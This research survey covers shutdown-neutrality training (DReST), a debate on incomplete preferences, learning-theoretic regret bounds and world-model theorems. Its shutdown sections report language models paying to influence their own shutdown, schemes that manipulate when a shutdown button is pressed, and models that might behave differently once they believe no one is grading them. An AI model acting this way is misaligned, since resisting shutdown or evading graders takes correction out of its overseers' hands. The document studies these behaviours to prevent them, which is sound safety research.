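In a typical grid, the agent shuts down after two moves unless it steps on a button that gives it one more. It can reach a coin worth 2 in the short run and a coin worth 4 in the long one. The experiments measure two things. *Neutrality* in the experimental sense is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

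−Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length),

which is 0 if the agent always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each of two lengths half the time. *Usefulness* is the share of the best possible score that it achieves, given the length it picked.

Cullen and colleagues trained networks with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms for 100 million steps each, then tested them on new grids. With an ordinary reward, the networks scored 0 on neutrality for both algorithms, and 0.67 and 0.64 on usefulness. With DReST, they scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, and 0.74 on usefulness for both algorithms. The researchers hadn't expected usefulness to rise. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

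### Experiments on language models

The first results for language models looked even better. Cullen and colleagues reported near-perfect neutrality for two models with 8 billion parameters. In situations like the legal summary, DReST cut the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. But in October 2026 they announced that part of the effect came from the order in which the prompts listed the options. They repeated the work with four other models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

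The new training set has 2,048 prompts. Most describe a task and offer four options, which combine strong or weak work with early or late shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained each model five times with DReST and five times with an ordinary reward, then tested it on kinds of task it hadn't seen. One test measured neutrality as before. Another had 500 gambles like the legal summary, a type of prompt that never appeared in training. A third had 300 gambles in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score only slightly, typically by 0.4 points.

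| Model | Neutrality score, ordinary → DReST | Pays to influence shutdown, ordinary → DReST | Same, when the gain is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

Usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above. Every model moved in the direction the theory predicts, on a kind of choice it had never been trained on.

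The evidence mostly suggests that DReST didn't just make the models more erratic. They still chose to influence shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their results at a given length, and at most 8% of the time when it lowered both those results and the expected score. Random noise also can't explain why Qwen fell from 71% to 45%, because noise pushes a choice between two options towards 50%, not past it. The argument about noise is weaker for Granite, which barely crossed 50%, and doesn't apply to the other two models.

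The size of the effect is less encouraging. According to the theorem, an agent that satisfies POST and the other conditions never pays to influence shutdown. With the number of answers collected, a model choosing by fair coin toss would score about 0.90 on neutrality, and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.88. So the model came close to satisfying POST, the theorem's main assumption, but it still paid three times out of four. Perhaps it satisfied POST only in the simple choices it was trained on, or perhaps it broke one of the other conditions.

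### Do incomplete preferences lead to bad choices?

Researchers also dispute whether a capable agent would keep its preferential gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences follow plans that are worse by their own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but can't rank B against any of them. If it trades only for things it prefers, it will never swap A for B, even when B is the only route to A+. If it trades freely between things it can't rank, it may swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up worse off than it started.

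An agent can avoid the second mistake by refusing A− once it has given up A. But then it acts as though it preferred B to A−. After many such choices, its preferences might become complete in practice, and Thornley's theorems would apply to it again. Sami Petersen calls this "trammelling".

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proved that incomplete preferences don't have to lead to bad choices. His agent looks ahead at whole plans instead of single trades. It rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and it remembers which plans it has ruled out. Such an agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had, as long as it knows what choices lie ahead. He proved similar results for agents uncertain about what will happen. He thinks Wentworth and Lorell reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed an agent that looks only one step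 ahead and stays put unless offered something it prefers.

He also proved limits on trammelling when an agent faces choices it didn't foresee. If those choices involve no new outcomes, none of its gaps close. If new outcomes do appear, some gaps can close, but at least one outcome from each group of mutually comparable outcomes stays unranked against those from the other groups. In Thornley's design, all runs of the same length form one group. An agent could therefore face any number of choices and still have no preference between the best short run and the best long one. The proofs don't cover chance events, which Petersen left for later work.

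In an exchange under the post, Wentworth didn't dispute the proofs but thought they addressed the wrong question. Petersen's agent begins with several acceptable plans, picks one, and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. If that plan includes keeping the button unpressed, the agent will prevent people from pressing it, even though another plan would have been equally acceptable.

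Petersen replied that a choice doesn't reveal a preference. A mule that can't compare hay with water still has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off, anyone can predict where it will end up, but next time it might go the other way. He said the list of acceptable plans matters because it shows whether the agent has any reason to change its chance of being shut down. He agreed that this alone doesn't make an agent safe and that the rest of Thornley's proposal has to do that.

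Wentworth also worried that an agent might cause shutdown in some situations and prevent it in others. An example shows how Neutrality could fail to rule this out. Suppose an agent is equally likely to get a valuable assignment, worth 10 points in a long run, or a dull one, worth 6. A short run is worth 4 in both cases, and people press the button half the time. Before it learns which assignment it has, the agent considers a scheme that makes the chance of a long run 90% if the assignment is valuable and 10% if it is dull. The overall chance of shutdown is still 50%, but the average long run is now worth 9.6 points instead of 8, and short runs are worth the same as before. If the scheme uses no resources, Neutrality *requires* the agent to adopt it, even though people would no longer decide when the agent stops.

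If the scheme takes a point from every run, the loss deters the agent only partly. Before the agent knows its assignment, long runs are still better on average and short runs are worse, so Neutrality doesn't determine whether it tampers. Once it knows its assignment, tampering makes both lengths worse, and a neutral agent declines. The danger therefore comes from agents that can commit to a plan in advance. Petersen maintained that an agent using his rule would have no reason to shift probability between such options. Wentworth suggested working through a case like this in detail, but the discussion ended without resolving the question.

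### Do trained models have preferences of this kind?

The behavioural definition lets researchers apply the theorems to a neural network without knowing what, if anything, it wants. Ordinary language models have preferences about when they shut down under this definition, because they nearly always chose the same trajectory length in a given situation before DReST training.

But the definition depends on models choosing at random when they have no preference, which they do badly. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that even leading models fail to sample properly from simple probability distributions. For example, models asked to write a multiple-choice question are heavily biased towards making "C" the right answer. A model that always picks the same option may therefore have a habit rather than a preference. Similarly, order effects forced Cullen and colleagues to redo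 their experiments, because a model that always picks the first option looks random when someone shuffles the list. When they kept the order fixed in the new experiments, almost all of the randomness remained.

The theorems also assume that preferences are consistent across situations, so that a model's choice between two options doesn't change when a third appears, and its simple choices carry over to gambles. Nobody has shown that language models meet these assumptions, and the results for gpt-oss-20b are some evidence against the second.

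DReST doesn't depend on any of this being true. Developers can give the reward to any system whose run length they can observe, then check whether it resists shutdown less. The theorems provided the idea and a testable prediction, which is more than most results in agent foundations have provided. But the argument that DReST would still work on a system too capable to test safely does depend on the theorems' conditions.

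It also depends on why the model chooses at random. The experiments on o3 suggest that some models learn to work out what their grader rewards. Such a model might vary its run length because DReST rewards this, and stop doing so once it believes that nobody is grading it. Thornley hypothesizes that POST will be easier to instil reliably than human values, because it is simple and trainers can always see how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations, and to try DReST on agents that browse the web and operate computers.

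## Regret bounds and learnability in the learning-theoretic agenda

The shutdown theorems take an agent's preferences as given and show what follows from them. The learning-theoretic agenda, which Vanessa Kosoy leads, studies how well an agent can learn to act when it doesn't know what kind of world it is in. The usual measure is regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than it could have if it had known its environment and followed the best policy.

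Let U(π, e) be the total reward that a policy π can expect over T rounds in environment e. The regret of a learner L is

R(T) = (max over π of U(π, e)) − U(L, e).

A regret bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For example, a learner whose regret never exceeds √T points loses at most 100 points in 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and at most 1,000 points in a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. A learner that keeps making the same mistake at a constant rate has linear regret. A set of environments is learnable if one learning method has sublinear regret in all of them.

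Unlike the theorems about logical induction, a regret bound can include a rate, so people can calculate how long they would have to wait for good behaviour. But it limits only the total loss. If the system can lose at most one point per round, a loss of 1,000 points could come from many tiny errors or from 1,000 consecutive rounds in which it does the worst thing it can.

### From a regret bound to a safe system

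Regret measures performance, so it isn't obvious why someone working on safety would want to bound it. Kosoy's answer is that if the reward reflects what people want, a learner with low regret serves them almost as well as a system that understood their world from the start. In outline, the intended route to a safe system is this:

1. Describe mathematically an AI system, the people it serves, and how it can find out what they value.
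2. Prove that some learning algorithm has low regret as measured by those values, even though it can't observe them directly.
3. Find a version of the algorithm that runs in a reasonable time.
4. Check that the real system and its surroundings satisfy the assumptions of the proof.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares the role of proofs in AI alignment to their role in cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. But it gives people a list of assumptions to check, instead of a series of informal arguments, any of which may contain an unnoticed mistake. Kosoy also argues that without a theory, nobody can be confident that experimental results will carry over to larger systems or new algorithms.

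The second step would make a bound a safety result. Without it, a learner with low regret is just good at getting reward, which makes it more dangerous if the reward is badly chosen. The bounds proved so far mostly concern learners that already know how to calculate their reward from what they observe. Kosoy has proposed Physicalist Superimitation, a protocol for learning and acting on a user's values, but describes it as hypothetical.

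Kosoy also gives a more general reason for studying agents. An AI system that lacks some fundamental aspect of intelligent agency is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AI, and a system that has that aspect without anyone understanding how is probably misaligned. This argument makes nearly any theorem about the foundations of agency relevant to alignment, so it doesn't help researchers choose between theorems. The route from regret bound to safe system is more useful for choosing, because researchers can ask which of its steps a theorem advances.

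### Traps

Ordinary regret bounds don't apply to the agents Kosoy has in mind, partly because some mistakes are permanent. In a version of an example from Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a machine has two buttons. One gives the learner a point for every press, and the other breaks the machine so that it never gives points again. The good button is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other.

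Suppose a learner presses the left button first with probability *p*. Over T rounds, its expected loss is at least (1 − *p*)T in the first world and at least *p*T in the second. These bounds add up to T, so the expected loss is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds, which is linear regret. Experimenting doesn't help, because the first press may cause a permanent loss. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI considers every computable environment, including both of these, so it has no sublinear regret bound either.

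Learning theorists usually avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the learner after each one or don't count lasting harm from earlier episodes against it. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good episodic bounds for broad enough sets of environments end up entering every trap they encounter, because they never stop exploring. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for a surgical robot.

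Even without traps, learning can be impractically slow. In another example from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent has to type a password, and a wrong attempt sends it back to the start. A 30-bit password has about a billion possibilities, so the agent needs about half a billion attempts on average. Yet the game is very simple to describe, and an agent that knew the password could reach the reward in about 30 moves. A good bound therefore can't depend only on how simple the world is and how quickly an agent can get around in it.

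### Learning from an advisor

Kosoy's 2019 paper deals with traps by letting the learner ask for help. In each round, the learner either acts or lets an advisor act and observes the advisor's action. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long run. It doesn't have to be good at the task, and if no action is dangerous, it can act completely at random.

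With the two buttons, a learner could delegate its first move and see the advisor press left. The advisor would never do this if the left button broke the machine, so the learner now knows which world it is in. The general algorithm works similarly:

1. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor.
2. At regular intervals it uses Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acting as if it were true.
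3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe. If not, it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs after each observation and drops any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

Kosoy proved that if the learner plans over about *n* rounds, its regret grows no faster than *n*^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates grows roughly like *n*^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times as far ahead therefore multiplies the regret bound by only 1,000 and the typical number of delegations by about 10. The result is attractive because the learner needs supervision in a smaller share of rounds the further ahead it plans.

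However, the bound depends heavily on the number of hypotheses, N. The version that holds for every hypothesis guarantees nothing until *n* is larger than about N⁶, unless a constant in the theorem is very small. With 1,000 hypotheses, that is 10¹⁸ rounds. Kosoy expected other kinds of bound to be possible and left them for later work.

When Kosoy presented the wider agenda in 2018, a critic asked why the advisor's actions would be safe if the AI system were building a nuclear reactor and the advisor didn't understand reactors. Kosoy suggested that the advisor could keep a diary of its reasoning. The AI system, which learns to act as the advisor might, would then have to explain reactors in the diary before building one. The critic thought this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent, which is itself a hard problem. Kosoy replied that transparency would at least follow from the way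 the system learns, but had no formal analysis of the idea.

Kosoy also acknowledged that an advisor may only move the difficulty elsewhere, since humanity had no advisor and still avoided destroying itself. One speculative explanation was that people live in a fairly forgiving environment, where a small group can't easily ruin everything. The critic replied that people also avoid disasters such as nuclear war by thinking about them. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a post by a scholar on the SERI MATS research programme, concludes that no existing theory has a good account of how an agent should behave when there may be traps.

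### Worlds that no hypothesis describes

The theorem about advisors also assumes realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. This is unrealistic for an agent in the real world, which is far more complicated than anything the agent can model. Kosoy pointed out in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that the world also contains the agent, which can't have a perfect model of itself.

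Other agents cause the same difficulty. Reflective oracles let agents have consistent beliefs about others as powerful as themselves, but Kosoy objects that all the agents have to use the same oracle, as if someone had coordinated their designs in advance.

The SERI MATS post shows that a regret bound doesn't guarantee that a learner will do reasonably well in worlds outside its set of hypotheses, even if that set is broad. Suppose that a learner sees a light flash red or green after each move, and assumes that the colour is random, with odds that depend only on the move it has just made. It has a good move and a bad move, and the bad one loses it a point. One possible policy is to make the bad move for as long as the lights have strictly alternated, starting with red, and then make the good move forever.

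If the lights are like fair coin tosses, the policy makes two bad moves on average before the pattern breaks. With other odds the average is never much higher, so the policy has very low regret in every world the learner considers. But if a simple machine makes the lights alternate, the policy makes the bad move forever. The post's author admits that the example seems contrived and that real training might not produce such a learner. Still, the example proves that low regret inside a set of hypotheses isn't enough.

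The usual response in learning theory is an agnostic guarantee, which makes no assumption about the environment and ensures only that the learner will do about as well as the best strategy on some list. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), such guarantees work well only in limited settings. In reinforcement learning, where actions affect what happens next, they usually require an impractical amount of data.

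### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel's own response is infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest unspecified. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. An agent can learn and use this pattern without modelling the other bits, even if no computer could predict them.

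The agent judges each option by the worst distribution in the set. For example, suppose one slot machine pays one point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a second pays one point with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round for any reason, and an adversary may even be choosing them. At worst, the first machine pays 0.3 points on average and the second pays 0.4, so the agent chooses the second.

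A Bayesian agent first has to turn these ranges into probabilities. If it considers every value in a range equally likely, it also prefers the second machine, whose average is 0.6 compared with 0.5 for the first. But if the first machine's range were 0.3 to 0.95, its average would be 0.625, and the Bayesian agent would switch to it. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second machine.

Regret needs a new definition too. Let *h*(*x*) be the set of distributions that the true hypothesis *h* allows when the agent chooses option *x*. The best guaranteed reward per round is

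V = max over *x* of (min over P in *h*(*x*) of the expected reward under P),

and the learner's regret over T rounds is T × V minus the total reward it can expect. In the slot machine example V is 0.4. A learner that earns 0.4 per round has no regret, even if the first machine was paying 0.7 all along.

Infra-Bayesianism accepts this lower standard in exchange for weaker assumptions. It still requires a form of realizability, because the truth has to lie inside one of the learner's sets, but that is much easier to arrange than one exactly correct hypothesis. Including the set of all possible distributions would ensure it, but the worst case in that set is as bad as anything can be, so the guarantee would be worthless. The usefulness of infra-Bayesianism therefore depends on whether people can find sets that are wide enough to contain the real world but narrow enough to give a meaningful guarantee.

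The theory also needs its own rule for learning from observations. An agent that simply applied Bayes' rule to each distribution in a set might abandon a plan halfway through even though nothing unexpected had happened. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by tracking the reward the agent would have received in situations that its observations have ruled out. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. Kosoy considers the connection with reinforcement learning to be the main novelty.

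### A sequence of bounds

The theory is useful for learning only if agents of this kind can have low regret. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proved regret bounds for a simple case. In a multi-armed bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms". Here each arm has an unknown set of distributions, and an opponent picks one from the set in every round. For a family of problems similar to linear bandits, where an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, the regret bound grows in proportion to √T.

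The bound depends on the number of dimensions in the problem and on a geometric quantity that ordinary bandits don't have. A hypothesis restricts an arm's average outcome to a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the space of possible outcomes. If this line or plane barely touches the edge of the space, a small error in its position can greatly change which outcomes the hypothesis allows, and therefore the worst case. The bound gets weaker as the hypotheses get closer to this situation.

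*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), presented at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, gives a much more general theory. It extends a framework by Dylan Foster and colleagues that covers bandits and much of reinforcement learning. The bounds depend on a measure of the trade-off between earning reward now and gathering information. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine which problems a learner can solve with regret below some power of T smaller than T itself, such as T^0.9. The algorithm forms its beliefs in much the same way as the market in logical induction. The paper improves the best known bounds for robust linear bandits and for a basic form of robust reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy state that they don't address computational efficiency.

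*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025; COLT 2026) applies a similar idea to prediction. The learner may give several answers to a question, and it succeeds if at least one is correct and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes the best learner makes over N questions stays constant, grows like √N or grows like N, depending on the set of hypotheses. Intermediate rates, such as N^(3/4), are impossible.

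Nobody yet had an efficient algorithm for robust linear bandits, and Kosoy had guessed that this was mainly because nobody had got around to finding one. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case in which the arms and outcomes each form a ball. It runs in polynomial time, and its regret still grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. This rate is close to the best possible, since ordinary linear bandits are included and no learner can beat √T on those.

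Their learner uses an ellipsoid to record which combinations of arm and outcome it has seen evidence for. It picks the arm with the best worst case according to this record and plays it repeatedly. If the average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so there can't be many. Between enlargements, the arm has to yield nearly as much reward as the learner expected.

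In the first version, the learner played each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking, which gave a regret bound of about T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, improved this to √T with a learner that checks after every round and stops early if something is wrong. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from about 10,000 points to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

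Kosoy's guess was right for this case, but Kosoy and Pathak also proved that small changes make the problem NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm can solve it in general. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. This is an ordinary case, because the possible probabilities for any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The difficulty is usually in planning, since even a learner that knew the true hypothesis couldn't efficiently find the best arm. But they also give an example in which planning is easy and learning is still hard.

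### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues reported what they call the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*). It handles only small problems with no changing state. As a check, they gave it hypotheses that each contained a single distribution and ran it on four two-armed bandits. It made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

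Aryal and colleagues then tested the two slot machines with payout probabilities in the ranges 0.3–0.7 and 0.4–0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second machine, which at worst pays 0.3 less per round than the first, whereas the first could pay 0.5 less than the second. But the Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with evenly spread beliefs would also have chosen the second machine.

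A third experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box or both the closed box and another containing $1. A predictor has put $10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that one, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. Taking one box is better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the infra-Bayesian agent took one box. The experiment tested how the agent decides but not how it learns, because the researchers had told it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

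In the most informative experiment, the agent did have to learn which of two arms gives a point with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of taking away 1,000 points. This is not a trap in Kosoy's sense, because the agent can carry on afterwards. The infra-Bayesian agent treats the "safe" and "risky" worlds as possibilities to guard against, without assigning them probabilities. The baselines were two kinds of Bayesian agent, one that always takes the action that looks best and one that uses Thompson sampling.

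| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its initial estimate of that share | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, best-looking action | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, best-looking action | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
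| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, best-looking action | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents that were badly wrong about the danger, but no better than the best Bayesian agent that was right about it. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 100 times that of the best Bayesian agent, because it hardly ever played the better arm.

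The baseline agents also had to greatly underestimate the risk to fail. The reported losses imply that playing the dangerous arm loses an average of 9.6 points per round in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was dangerous would therefore avoid it if it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4%. A cautious designer could give an agent such a prior without infra-Bayesianism. Aryal and colleagues also didn't compare their agent with existing robust reinforcement learning methods, which also plan for the worst case.

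The experiments show that the definitions can be implemented as a working program, which was not obvious from the theory. They don't yet confirm the regret bounds, since Aryal and colleagues note that the bounds for their agent are still linear.

### How well the bounds serve as milestones

This sequence is easier to assess than most progress in agent foundations. A theory covering reinforcement learning is clearly more general than one covering only bandits, and a regret bound of √T is clearly better than one of T^(2/3). A matching lower bound shows that an upper bound can't be improved much.

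Kosoy also announced some of the goals in advance. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed extending the bandit results to full reinforcement learning, and studying how much computation they require, as open directions. By the end of 2026 there were substantial results on both. But the list doesn't show how close the agenda is to completion. Kosoy was fairly optimistic in 2023 that it would lead to a solution to alignment, but wrote that most of the work still lay ahead and that it was much harder to tell whether the solution would come in time.

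Outsiders can also judge the results. Besides the two COLT papers, a short version of the thesis appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and other learning theorists have studied closely related questions. For instance, *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) analyses learners that face questions with several right answers. However, reviewers in this field mainly judge whether a paper is good learning theory. The abstract of *Ambiguous Online Learning* mentions recommendation algorithms and data compression as applications, but not AI safety. Publication is good evidence of quality, which Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found hard to judge in MIRI's work, but it doesn't show whether the results are relevant to alignment.

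Critics also ask what the new theory adds to the old one. The SERI MATS post set out to answer this and found the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", though its author thought the theory might plausibly bring a solution closer. The later bandit results of 2024 answer part of the criticism. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of robust ones, and regret grows at the same rate in both. The weaker assumptions therefore slow learning only a little, though the theory measures the learner against a less demanding standard.

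A more serious doubt is whether any of this will apply to neural networks. One sceptic in an online discussion thought it quite possible that no learning algorithm with strong formal guarantees will ever reach human-level ability. The sceptic could picture such guarantees for an algorithm that plays slot machines, but not for one that has to discover new concepts.

Kosoy replied to the neural network question in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing average regret relative to some natural prior (a way of weighting possible environments). The claim covers algorithms that use deep neural networks, but nobody yet knows how to describe the prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

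This may well be true, since deep learning could hardly work so well without favouring some kinds of environment over others. But the claim is only informative if the prior is "natural", because a prior picked afterwards to fit an algorithm's behaviour would explain nothing. Without knowing the prior and the rate, people can't use the bound to calculate anything about a particular network. Finding them would be a major advance in the theory of deep learning. Kosoy considers that subject relevant but gives it low priority, because many academics already work on it and breakthroughs might make AI more capable.

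Kosoy also noted in 2018 that learning a neural network exactly is intractable in general, although training usually works in practice. The new hardness results might likewise matter less to engineers than they seem to. But this gap between theory and practice also means that worst-case theory doesn't explain why the most successful learning algorithms succeed. A regret bound for a neural network might therefore have to assume that training finds a good solution, and whether it does is one of the main things people worried about alignment want to know.

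## World-model theorems: results about any agent that performs well

World-model theorems show that any agent that performs well on a wide range of tasks must contain accurate information about its environment, whatever learning algorithm produced it. Regret bounds, by contrast, start with a learning algorithm and show how well it will perform. Proving anything about how neural networks learn is difficult, and world-model theorems look like a promising way around that difficulty.

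John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research programme of this kind. Wentworth wanted to know what sort of thing a goal or a world model is, for instance whether a utility function describes a goal well and what its inputs should be. A selection theorem would help by showing the kinds of agents that evolution, machine learning or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. One reader thought such theorems could reveal likely properties of agents that people build by accident. A couple of years later, another reader had seen little research on them and wondered whether they were too hard for the field at that stage.

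Theorems like this are easy to overstate. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem proves only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could prescribe the same action in every state, so the regulator need not be a model in any ordinary sense.

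### Agents that adapt to change

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. Someone intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value, and tells the agent, which must then choose well without further training. A doctor is in this position after moving to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment.

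Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such intervention, including random mixtures of interventions, then in almost all environments its decisions determine a complete causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model includes which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. If the agent's expected utility can fall short of the best possible by up to δ, each recovered probability has an error of at most γ(δ), which is 0 when δ is 0 and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered model may then omit weak causal links.

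The proof relies on finding mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent has to decide, without looking outside, whether to carry an umbrella, and gets a point if its choice suits the weather. A machine makes it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is 20%, the total chance is *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which reaches 50% when *q* is 0.375. An optimal agent starts carrying the umbrella at that point, so an observer who sees the switch can work backwards to the 20%. The observer can also combine the machine with other interventions, such as forcing a barometer's needle to "low". If the agent still switches at 0.375, it is acting as though the barometer has no effect on the rain.

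Richens and Everitt tested the method on simulated data from 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. They also proved a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after any of these interventions.

The agent has to perform well under interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. Its decision must also not affect anything else that its utility depends on, which excludes most of what an agent does in the world. Richens and Everitt think this second restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

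### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues removed that restriction in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They study a Markov decision process with finitely many states and no reward function. They assume that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. They use "world model" to mean a set of estimates of those probabilities. The term has other meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes video generators and learned simulators.

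Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, and then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Its policy must also be deterministic.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

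|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

When δ is small and *n* is large, the error scales roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*, so the model gets more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals.

To see how the extraction works, suppose someone has spilled oil in the three-room world, so that a robot trying to go right from B reaches C only 30% of the time.

1. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can make its first move to the left, then try to go right from B 100 times and reach C *at most k* times. Or it can make its first move to the right, then make the same 100 attempts and reach C *more than k* times.
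2. The robot can't change how often its attempts succeed. The best it can do is to pick the likelier alternative with its first move.
3. The experimenter repeats this for different values of *k*. When *k* is 29, the chance of at most 29 successes is 46%, so the robot goes right. When *k* is 30, the chance of at most 30 is 55%, so it goes left.
4. The switch at 30 reveals that the robot is acting on a probability of about 30 in 100.

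Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model. Even if the robot succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5), the switch must still fall between 28 and 32. The general bound is looser. For 100 attempts, which correspond to a depth of 201, it guarantees an error of at most 6.5 percentage points.

If the robot switches at 40, it is acting on a mistaken belief. Richens and colleagues show that the method then recovers the robot's own model, provided the robot does nearly as well as possible according to that model.

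The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, but not how likely that result is. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability.

They tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With the deepest goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. This was better than the theorem guarantees, because it gives no error bound for agents that fail completely at some goals, as all of these did. Each agent planned with an explicit world model. The extraction method had no access to this model, so the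 experiment is a fair test of the method, but it can't show that an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

The assumption that the policy is deterministic matters a great deal. A robot that ignores its instructions and moves left or right at random satisfies each of the goals in the example exactly half the time, because its first move picks one of the alternatives by chance and its wandering eventually produces 100 attempts. No robot can succeed more than 100% of the time, so this one meets the standard of δ = 0.5 on all of these goals, even though its first moves carry no information about the oil.

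For this reason, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies only when δ is below one half. Santiago Cifuentes, who did this work at Dovetail, also proves that an experimenter can recover the transition probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent.

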